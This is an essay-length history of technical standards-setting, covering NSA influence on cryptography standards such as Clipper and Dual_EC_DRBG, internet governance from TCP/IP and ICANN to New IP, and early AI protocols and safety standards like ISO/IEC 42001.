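The NSA also tried to influence what researchers could publish. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned a professional association of engineers that its cryptography papers might break export law. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone, but the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, soon had lawyers draft a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. The bill failed, and Inman settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could submit papers for review before publication.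 The reviewers asked for few changes.

### Clipper and the engineers' replies

By the early 1990s ordinary computers could run strong ciphers, and the American government worried that police would no longer be able to listen to telephone calls. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that encrypted calls with an NSA cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit key was much harder to search for than the DES key, but the government kept the cipher's design secret. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's built-in key. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, decrypt the block and listen.

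NIST made the scheme a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although nearly everybody who commented on the draft opposed it. Within months Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to defeat the police access. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to verify the block, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Skipjack would still encrypt the call, but the police would recover nothing useful from the block.

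Blaze's result embarrassed the government, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway. A secure telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held, and people who distrusted the scheme could use published ciphers instead. The government bought several thousand Clipper telephones, but almost nobody else bought any. The government had plenty of expertise and could set rules for its own departments, but the standard was voluntary for everyone else, so Clipper's success depended on adoption. When the government finally published Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, which left the full cipher unbroken but with very little safety margin.

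In 1996, American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally sell only software with short keys abroad. That August, the two leadership committees of the IETF, the engineers' body that decides by rough consensus, published RFC 1984. (RFCs are the IETF's numbered documents, and the committees chose this number for George Orwell's novel.) RFC 1984 opposed both the export controls and key escrow, the storage of users' keys with a third party, because they would weaken security for everybody on the internet and a store of keys would attract thieves. The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, mainly under pressure from American software companies that were losing sales, though the engineers' arguments helped the companies.

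RFC 2804, published in May 2000, explained the IETF's decision not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. American law already required telephone companies to build in a way for police to listen, and as calls moved onto the internet, participants had a long public argument about whether the IETF should design one too. The IETF decided against it because its standards had to work in countries with different laws, and because adding a way to listen in makes a protocol more complicated and therefore easier to attack. The document took no position on whether wiretapping was right. Other organisations, including ETSI, wrote interception standards instead, and Cisco published its own method in 2004.

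The third reply came after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents in 2013 that described surveillance on a scale few engineers had expected. RFC 7258, published in May 2014, classed pervasive monitoring as an attack regardless of motive and told designers to be ready to explain how they had taken it into account.

An older version of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, allowed an organisation to decrypt all its recorded traffic with one long-term key. The IETF removed that option from the version it finished in 2018, over the objections of banks that used it to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. ETSI then published a variant that restored the option under the name "Enterprise TLS", and changed the name after the IETF complained. The IETF had no power to stop another body from publishing a weaker standard.

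### Two standards from one agency

NIST needed a replacement for DES, which *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) describes as increasingly vulnerable to better attacks and faster computers. NIST ran the search for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) very differently from the search that produced DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to submit ciphers with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, on condition that anyone could use the winner without paying royalties. Submitters had to explain their designs.

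Fifteen teams entered NIST's competition, and they spent much of the next two years attacking one another's work in public. At the first conference, in August 1998, rival cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as its designers had presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and asked for more attacks. In a survey at the last conference, 86 people favoured Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and 10 opposed it. IBM's entry had 13 in favour and 84 against.

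NIST picked Rijndael in October 2000 and published its reasons at length. Some cryptographers would have preferred Serpent, a slower finalist with a larger safety margin, but they could see how NIST had weighed speed against safety. DES's users had waited seventeen years for an explanation of its S-boxes, but Daemen and Rijmen built Rijndael's S-box from a short algebraic formula, so anybody could recompute the table and confirm that nobody had slipped in a number for a hidden purpose.

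In 2003 the NSA approved AES for classified information, and companies around the world adopted it. CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard* reported on a study that NIST had commissioned. According to ExecutiveGov, the study estimated that the benefits to the economy were 1,976 times the cost. That ratio is far less precise than it looks, because the study relied on a survey of users and on guesses about what they would have done without AES.

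In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved random number generators. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is. The NSA had supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, and cryptographers had already noticed that it was very slow and that its output was slightly uneven.

The design depends on two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number afterwards is impossibly slow on an ordinary computer. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and does two things at each step:

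- It calculates *s*Q and outputs most of the result's first coordinate.
- It calculates *s*P and keeps the first coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the constants had first picked a number *d* and then set P = *d*Q. That person could take an output, guess the 16 bits that the generator leaves out, and recover the point *s*Q. The guessing takes about 65,000 tries, which a computer can do quickly. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which determines the next secret number and therefore every later output. Nobody who lacks *d* can tell whether the constants were chosen this way.

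Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said there was no way to know whether anybody had kept *d*, and they accused nobody of doing so. The standard described how users could generate their own constants, but a product had to use the official ones to get government certification. NIST left the standard in place for six more years.

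In September 2013 newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had written the standard and become its sole editor. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator. Reuters later reported that RSA Security, a major supplier, had accepted a $10 million contract to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. The company denied that it had knowingly put a flaw in. NIST removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard in April 2014.

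Emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague on the drafting committee replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key, and that the NSA had ruled out a safer way of generating Q and did not want that alternative discussed in public. NIST's advisory committee asked outside experts to review the affair. In July 2014 they reported that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own. They recommended that NIST keep consulting the NSA, as the law requires, but feel free to reject its advice.

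Most cryptographers now treat the backdoor as a fact, as Cook (2026) does in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. It is not strictly proven, because nobody has published *d*, but the 2004 exchange is hard to explain otherwise. The design also put users of American products at risk. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the company's Q with one of their own, which would have let them read its customers' encrypted traffic.

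NIST developed both AES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG under the same law, with advice from the NSA. The AES entrants had to justify their designs to rivals who wanted to break them. The committee drafting Dual_EC_DRBG accepted two unexplained constants because it trusted the NSA, which had supplied them.

### Simon and Speck

ISO and IEC had also included Dual_EC_DRBG in one of their standards, which made some national delegations wary when the United States proposed two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck. The agency had published these small, fast ciphers in 2013 for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and electronic tags.

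Outside cryptographers found no serious weakness in either cipher. But the NSA at first explained almost nothing about its design choices or its own attempts to break the ciphers, and when it published an explanation in 2017, critics said it left out too much. Delegates from Germany, Japan and Israel were among those who suspected that the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. The NSA offered to withdraw all but the strongest versions, but the committee still dropped the proposal in April 2018.

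The objectors may have turned down two good ciphers. They could not point to a flaw, and on a strict reading of rough consensus, an objection based on the designer's reputation is not a technical one. Such an objection is more reasonable when only the designer can supply the missing evidence. A cipher that has survived five years of outside attack could still fall to a method known only to the NSA. Secret knowledge had earlier made a cipher stronger, when DES was designed to resist differential cryptanalysis before outside researchers discovered the technique. The rejection was also incomplete, because a different committee, which handles radio tags, put both ciphers into its own standards later that year.

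### Post-quantum key exchange

A large quantum computer could break the methods that most of the internet uses to agree on encryption keys. In 2016 NIST started an open competition, modelled on the AES one, for replacements that would resist such a machine. The winning method for agreeing on keys, now called ML-KEM, became a standard in August 2024.

Most engineers trust the competition, but the mathematics is newer than the methods it replaces. In 2022, researchers used ordinary computers to break two other candidates that had reached the later rounds, one of them in about an hour on a single processor core. Browser makers therefore introduced ML-KEM in a hybrid with X25519, an established elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction to messages of more than a thousand bytes.

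In 2025 the IETF's TLS working group took up a specification for using ML-KEM alone, rather than in a hybrid with an older algorithm. The NSA and its British counterpart prefer this simpler design, and the NSA does not require hybrids for American national security systems. The German and French security agencies recommend hybrids. Supporters of the specification argued that one method is easier to implement correctly than two, that some customers would demand ML-KEM alone, and that the document would not mark it as recommended for general use.

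Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed X25519, led the opposition. He argued that it made no sense to remove a safeguard that added little overhead while ML-KEM and the software that runs it were so new, and that the NSA was using its purchasing power to spread a weaker option. The chairs decided there was rough consensus to adopt the draft. Bernstein himself counted about three supporters for every opponent, but he said rough consensus also required the group to answer the objections, and that it had not. He appealed without success, and the argument continued into 2026.

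Bernstein has a personal stake in X25519, though his point about the safety margin does not depend on that stake. The other side's best argument was that publishing a document does not force anybody to use it. That holds for browser makers, who choose for themselves, but is weaker for suppliers to the American government, which can make an optional specification a condition of sale.

### The findings of late 2026

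An old suspicion that the NSA had hidden a weakness in NIST's elliptic curves was largely settled in October 2026. NIST had adopted the curves for digital signatures in 2000, and they were generated from numbers, called seeds, that the NSA supplied. A one-way function called a hash turned each seed into part of a curve's equation, which kept the designer from choosing the equation directly. But a designer who knew of a secret weakness could have tried billions of seeds until one produced a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had not explained the seeds. The best available story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and had then forgotten the exact words.

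An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the computer's clock time on various dates in 1997 and 1998. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, reproduced the seeds with his own program.

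Using the clock left the NSA very little room to cheat. Valsorda (2026) calculates in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that even if the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about 2^30 choices, or a billion. A technique for planting a weak curve that Bernstein and the cryptographer Tanja Lange described in 2017 relied on 2^70 choices, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda found no convincing reason why roughly half of the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard.

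Even before this, few specialists had seriously suspected the curves. But the doubt had lasted more than two decades, and Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, thinks it eroded public trust in the systems that depend on them. A few lines about the clock in the original standard would have prevented the doubt. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, though he notes that the answer came just as post-quantum methods were about to replace both.

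By then, AI companies were also finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks in July, one that seriously weakened a new signature scheme called HAWK and another on a shortened version of AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that outsiders can easily check the first by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The second only speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so experts have to examine the argument. A computer-checked proof helps, provided somebody also checks that the theorem states the right thing.

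The findings made public in December came without code or an argument that others could check. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries a significant threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

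The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any further work limited to a small team in close contact with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had stopped. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If the reports are accurate, the agency was again asking researchers for voluntary restraint, as Inman had, but this time it was asking a few companies that had already told it what they had found.

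In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies say that researchers at each separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography, reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. The statement does not mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

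There is a good case for withholding the details while others still use the weak methods, and the companies' haste to replace their own systems is some evidence that they are sincere. But the statement does not name an algorithm, so the IETF's engineers can't tell how much protection the X25519 half of a hybrid adds. If the weakness affects elliptic curves, that half adds less than they thought, and the case for using ML-KEM alone is slightly stronger. If it affects something else, Bernstein's argument stands. The people who know which it is have agreed not to say, much as IBM's designers did in 1974. Other cryptographers can test ML-KEM by attacking it, but they can't check whether the unpublished method would work against it.

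## Internet standards and the attempts to bring them under governments

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cannot compel anyone to follow its standards, but nearly all the world's computers use its protocols. Governments have no special vote there. Its engineers owe their influence and independence partly to the United States government, which paid for the internet's development for more than twenty years and seldom told them how to do the work.

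In 1969 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, opened the ARPANET, the first network to use packet switching. A packet-switched network splits a message into small blocks and sends them separately, and the receiving computer reassembles them. Telephone companies wanted the network to set up a connection before any packets moved, as they did for phone calls. Louis Pouzin, a French researcher, preferred datagrams, packets that travel independently without such a connection.

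An international group of researchers agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975. Pouzin and the group's American chairman, Vint Cerf, offered it to the CCITT, the ITU committee that wrote telephone standards. The telephone engineers on the committee rejected it as too risky and untested, the historian Andrew Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*. Cerf resigned as chairman and went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn developed their own protocols with a small community of contractors and did not have to satisfy telephone monopolies.

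The result was TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves each packet towards its destination address but does not guarantee that it will arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end, which number the data and resend anything that goes missing. A network has to do very little to carry IP packets, so almost any network can join.

ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, and contractors who wanted to stay connected had to switch. The internet therefore began with a government mandate. ARPA could enforce it because it ran the network and the software contractors needed already existed.

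In January 1986, 21 researchers, all funded by the US government, held the first meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Equipment makers joined that October, and since then anyone has been free to attend. In 1993 the IETF moved from government support to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation.

### OSI and the American purchasing mandate

Many of the researchers whose protocol the CCITT had turned down went to ISO instead. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry, with American and French support, proposed that ISO set up a committee to write network standards that any manufacturer could use. They hoped to open a market that IBM and the telephone monopolies expected to dominate. The committee's design, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, with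 separate standards for each.

The old quarrel continued at ISO because the computer engineers needed the CCITT's telephone engineers as allies. The telephone engineers still wanted connections and the computer engineers still wanted datagrams, so the committee included both as options. This made OSI larger and more complicated, and allowed two products to follow the standard yet be unable to communicate with each other.

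Even so, by the mid-1980s OSI had the backing of IBM, most other large computer makers, the European Economic Community and many national governments. The US Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, accepted advice in 1985 to move to OSI. From September 1986, officials from 19 federal bodies drew up a list of OSI protocols for government purchases, according to *The NBS in Action*, from History of Computer Communications. The government published this profile, known as GOSIP, in August 1988. From 15 August 1990 the law required agencies to specify it whenever they bought network products, according to *GOSIP overview*, a government technical report. Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany published similar profiles.

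The mandate applied to products that hardly existed. In 1987 the Corporation for Open Systems, which companies had formed to promote and test OSI, chose TCP/IP for its internal network because one of its suppliers did not yet support OSI. Agencies that found OSI products faced a confusing set of options. TCP/IP was free to use, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time.

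The rule also applied to what agencies bought, not what they used. In 1994, observers told the trade publication Tech Monitor that agencies had left most of their OSI products unopened. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the spread of TCP/IP through government in the same years.

In September 1993 NIST set up a panel to review the policy. The panel recommended ending the mandate and asked the government to treat IETF standards as equal to those of official bodies. Bradner, a member of the IETF's steering group who had complained that senior managers gave IETF standards little respect, was delighted by the recommendation in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994). NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, from a talk by the panel member Milo Medin, record 81 comments on the draft. American organisations favoured it by two to one, organisations abroad opposed it by three to one, and most standards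 bodies objected strongly. The Commerce Department dropped the requirement in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

The government had tried and failed to make OSI the winner, but OSI was not just a bureaucrats' project. Some of the best network engineers of the time helped write it, and Russell considers their process more open than the one behind TCP/IP. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes an email exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's argument that the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. The OSI committees had to satisfy everybody who turned up. TCP/IP won with a narrower group of authors, a generous sponsor and a long head start in working software.

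### Rough consensus and running code

The internet's engineers later made openness one of their own principles. In July 1992 the leaders of the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the IETF, were worried that the internet would run out of addresses, because IP's 32-bit addresses allowed only about 4.3 billion. The board recommended that engineers consider replacing IP with an OSI protocol that had longer addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested at the IETF's meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the community soon removed the leaders responsible.

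At the same meeting, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a talk about the internet's future. One slide ended with a creed that IETF participants still repeat: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Clark proposed "rough consensus and running code" instead. Running code means software that people have built and tried. The IETF required at least two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could advance to the later stages of approval, so an ambiguous text usually failed before many people depended on it.

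Clark was less pleased with the IETF than the slogan suggests. On the slide after it, Clark (1992), in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, praised the IETF's members for "calling bad stuff bad" and building things that work, but thought them bad at setting a long-term direction. The address shortage showed this weakness. The IETF defined IPv6, its own replacement for the existing internet protocol, in the mid-1990s, but IPv6 carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic by 2013. Russell thinks the engineers dismissed OSI's technical ideas because they were biased against OSI, which rough consensus is supposed to prevent.

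### Names and numbers

Any two computers can use a protocol without anyone else's permission, but domain names need a single shared list. If two organisations both ran a ".com", the same web address could lead to two different places. To find a name ending in ".org", a computer first contacts one of the root servers, which sends back the location of the ".org" directory. Whoever edits the root file, which lists these directories, decides which endings exist. Governments that wanted control of the internet therefore took more interest in the root than in protocols such as TCP.

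For most of the internet's early history, one man looked after these lists. Jon Postel had begun recording names and numbers as a graduate student in Los Angeles and continued under contracts with ARPA. His operation became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. By 1998 the root consisted of thirteen servers. Network Solutions, a company with a government agreement, ran the master copy, and the other twelve copied from it every day, as NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) describes. (NTIA is the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.)

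In late January 1998, days before the government published its plans for the system, Postel asked the operators of the other servers to copy the file from a machine at the University of Southern California, where he worked. He had no approval from the government or Network Solutions. Eight servers switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, though Tech Monitor reported five at the time. The file was identical on both machines, so users noticed nothing. Postel told the operators to switch back on 3 February and called the exercise a test.

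Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published Postel's messages. The instruction of 28 January describes a "small step" towards a time when IANA would edit and publish the root itself, and does not mention a test. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on the internet, told Simon in a taped interview that Postel had suggested the word "test" during a telephone call, to save face. Magaziner said publicly that Postel had acted within his rights.

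In *Jon Postel's papers*, Gilmore (2025) gives a different motive. Gilmore belonged to a group that wanted to add seven new domain endings to compete with ".com", and he says Postel feared that Network Solutions would refuse to publish them. He also says that Magaziner threatened Postel's career. Gilmore was a party to the dispute and wrote 27 years later, so his account of the call may be unreliable. The motive he describes is compatible with Simon's, since Postel could have wanted both new endings and control for the engineers.

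The operators had no legal duty to follow Postel but did so because they trusted him. Postel gave way because the government paid for his work and regarded the root as its responsibility.

In June 1998 NTIA invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation with international representation to take over the root, because the government did not want to run it permanently. The engineers could not keep the job themselves, because businesses and trademark owners had complained that engineers dominated an earlier reform plan. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was formed in California that autumn. Postel was to be its chief technology officer, but he died in October, at almost the same time.

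The Commerce Department delegated the work to ICANN under a contract but still had to authorise every change to the root file, which gave the United States a veto. American officials treated the veto mostly as a clerical check, but other governments disliked depending on American restraint.

At the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, Brazil, China, South Africa and several Arab states objected to American control over a global resource. The American delegation refused to give it up. The governments compromised on an annual Internet Governance Forum, where states, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss such questions but not decide them.

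### The Dubai conference

Some governments next tried to extend their authority through a treaty. In December 2012 about 150 countries met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, the ITU's 1988 rules on how national networks connect and charge one another. An American-led bloc wanted the treaty to leave the internet alone, while Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East wanted more government oversight, as BusinessTech reported in *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012).

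Russia and its allies withdrew a proposal that would have given states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers. The final text still contained articles on network security and bulk email, and a non-binding resolution encouraging the ITU to take a larger part in internet policy. The ITU's secretary-general had promised to proceed by consensus, but near the end Iran called for a vote on a clause about states' access to telecommunications services. The clause passed 77 to 33. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada then announced that they would not sign.

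Of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed on the spot and 55 did not, according to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*. In 1988, 112 had signed. Some of the 55 may only have needed to consult their capitals, so fewer than 55 may have refused outright. The signatories governed about 3.8 billion people, more than half the world's population.

A majority of that size would have won a vote in the ITU, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* noted that the world now had two sets of rules, because the countries that rejected the new treaty kept the rules of 1988. The United States and much of Europe stayed out, so many of the largest internet companies and network operators worked outside the new treaty. Very little changed for internet users when it took effect in 2015.

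### The end of American oversight

American officials had opposed state control in Dubai while their own government still approved every change to the root. This position became harder to defend after Snowden's disclosures in 2013. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies called for a faster transfer of IANA to global oversight. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place.

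ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement for US government oversight. Under the new rules, groups representing domain registries, internet users and others can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. Governments advise through a committee, and the board needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice on which the governments all agree. A separate agreement lets the IETF keep its authority over the protocol numbers it defines.

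Some American politicians warned that the change would hand the internet to authoritarian states. Four state attorneys general sued to stop it, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Ten years later, no state or group of states has taken over the root. The United States keeps some influence because ICANN is still a California corporation under American law, but it gave up a power it could have kept.

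### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, the telecom operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a new set of internet protocols called "New IP". Huawei's engineers argued that the existing internet could not support uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls, which need data to arrive within strict time limits.

An ordinary IP packet carries little more than its addresses and its data, and a congested router may delay it or drop it. New IP would have changed the packet in three ways:

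- Addresses could have different lengths, and could identify a device, a service or a piece of content as well as a location.
- Each packet could carry a "contract", such as delivery within 20 milliseconds, which routers along the way would have to honour.
- The sender could mark parts of the data as less important, so that a congested router could discard those and forward the rest.

A delivery contract works only if every network on the route honours it, but a packet may cross networks owned by several companies that have no agreement with one another. Engineers can already give delivery guarantees inside a single managed network, such as a factory's, and the IETF had a working group on the subject. Under Huawei's plan, every network owner would have had to replace working equipment, and would have benefited only if all the others did the same.

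Critics worried more about government control. The plan included ways to verify where traffic came from and to cut off a source, which Huawei presented as protection against attacks that flood a website with data. A government could use the same tools to identify and silence a user. Huawei denied any such purpose and said the research was open to everyone. The technical papers did not settle whether the plan would be used this way, because much would have depended on who held the verification records.

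Huawei was already among the most active participants in the IETF, the obvious place for a new internet protocol, but engineers there would have asked which problem the existing protocols could not solve and would have expected working code. States hold the votes at the ITU, and developing countries often adopt its Recommendations in their own rules. ITU approval would also have made New IP an international standard under trade law, the status China had hoped to get for its Wi-Fi scheme.

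In March 2020, the IETF's leaders told the ITU that they saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the stated needs. The IETF has no vote in the ITU, so the outcome depended on governments. European and other Western delegations opposed the work, and enough governments repeated the engineers' objections that the ITU's study groups never took it up under that name. Its supporters later offered parts of it under other names.

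### The twenty-year review

The United Nations reviewed the results of the Geneva and Tunis summits in December 2025, and governments could have used the review to claim more authority. They agreed on 17 December, in the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi‑stakeholder in nature". They also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, after twenty years on temporary mandates, and asked it to organise a dialogue among governments in which others could take part.

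Governments adopted the text by consensus despite disagreement over state sovereignty, and set the next review for 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. They do not all read it the same way. The RCC, which brings together the communications administrations of Russia and other former Soviet states, lists support for a multilateral approach among its results. The wording leaves some room for this reading because it assigns each group its "respective roles and responsibilities" without defining them. But the forum cannot write standards, and the resolution gives no state new power over the bodies that write them.

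The resolution's paragraphs on AI deal mainly with training and access for developing countries, and welcome a dialogue open to governments and others. They contain no matching promise that AI governance must remain multi-stakeholder.

### AI protocols

Engineers still lead the development of the protocols that AI systems use to reach the rest of the internet. They have the most work left on communication between agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google published Agent2Agent, for messages between agents, in April 2025. Developers adopted both before any standards body had approved them, and the companies later moved them to foundations under the Linux Foundation. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, has hosted a community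 group on agent protocols since 2025, but such groups' reports are not W3C standards. So far, engineers at a few companies have had more control over these protocols than an open community like the IETF's.

The IETF is further along on identity. A website usually recognises a crawler, a program that collects web pages, by the name it sends or the network address it uses. Anyone can fake a name, and addresses change. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a method in which the crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature against a published key. The site can then tell whose crawler is visiting and decide whether to let it in.

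A third project concerns the use of published work to train AI. Since the 1990s, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid. The IETF's AI Preferences group is writing a vocabulary that would let publishers also say how others may use their content. The group aimed to finish by August 2025, but *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the work as still in progress that October. The vocabulary is difficult to write because search engines now use AI to write answers, which makes indexing a page harder to separate from using its content.

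The group has deliberately left enforcement out of its standard, which will not show whether an AI company has respected a preference. Flanagan found less duplication between the IETF and W3C than she had expected, perhaps because each group works on a similarly narrow problem.

### Why engineers kept their authority

Internet engineers kept their authority partly because their standards came with working code. OSI's supporters could point to a more complete design, but a network manager could install TCP/IP the same afternoon. An AI safety standard can partly meet this condition, since researchers can run the network break-in test on several models, publish the software and let others repeat it. But while engineers can confirm that a protocol works as soon as two computers exchange data, a passed safety test does not show that the test measured the right thing. Evidence of whether it did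 may come years later, from an accident.

Voluntary adoption also depended on what each user gained. A company that installed TCP/IP could reach everyone else who used it. Internet standards spread much more slowly when the benefit went to others. In May 2000 the IETF published advice that network providers should drop packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to hide and to flood their victims. The filter is cheap, but it protects other people's networks. More than twenty years later, researchers still find many providers that have not installed it. AI safety tests have the same weakness because they also mostly protect other people.

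The core protocols did not need inspectors either, because a computer that garbles TCP loses its connection and its owner fixes it. An AI model that fails a safety test works just as well for its owner as one that passes, and may reach customers sooner because nobody spent time on safeguards. The AI Preferences vocabulary is therefore the internet standard most like an AI safety standard, since any company can ignore it without losing its connection. Its predecessor, robots.txt, already has some outside support. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the companies that signed its copyright chapter promised that their crawlers would obey robots.txt.

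## AI safety standards while experts led, 2017 to 2024

ISO and IEC had been writing AI standards for six years before governments held their first summit on AI safety. Their joint committee on information technology founded an AI subcommittee, SC 42, in Vladivostok in 2017. Its delegates first met in Beijing in April 2018 and voted to put societal concerns on the agenda alongside technical ones. In December 2020 SC 42 had 6 published standards and 31 participating countries, according to ISO. By 2025 it had 40 standards, 61 more under way, 49 participating countries and over 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

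The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat, and an American engineer, Wael William Diab, has chaired the committee from the beginning. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identifies him as a senior director at Huawei in January 2018, sixteen months before the US government put the company on its Entity List.

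It is hard to know how much AI companies influenced SC 42's texts. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposes or drafts the standards of such bodies. They also warn that people who write standards have a stake in seeing more of them.

### ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat each risk, consider the systems' effects on individuals and society, and audit its own work. An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk, grouped under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The organisation may leave out some controls if it documents its reasons. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

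The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), sets no limit on acceptable risk. Each organisation sets its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", and its managers approve whatever risk remains. In the network break-in test, one developer could tolerate a 1 percent success rate and another 20 percent, and both could hold the same certificate. Auditors would check that each had a sound procedure, followed it and obeyed the law, but the standard would give them no figure for judging the 20 percent.

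This design is reasonable for a document that has to suit a hospital, a bank and a chatbot company, and ISO's older quality management standard works in much the same way. But the certificate describes a company's management, and a customer could easily mistake it for a finding that the company's models are safe.

In SC 42's 2025 business plan, the working group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" for five or more years ahead. Several leading companies were already trying to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

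### The NIST framework

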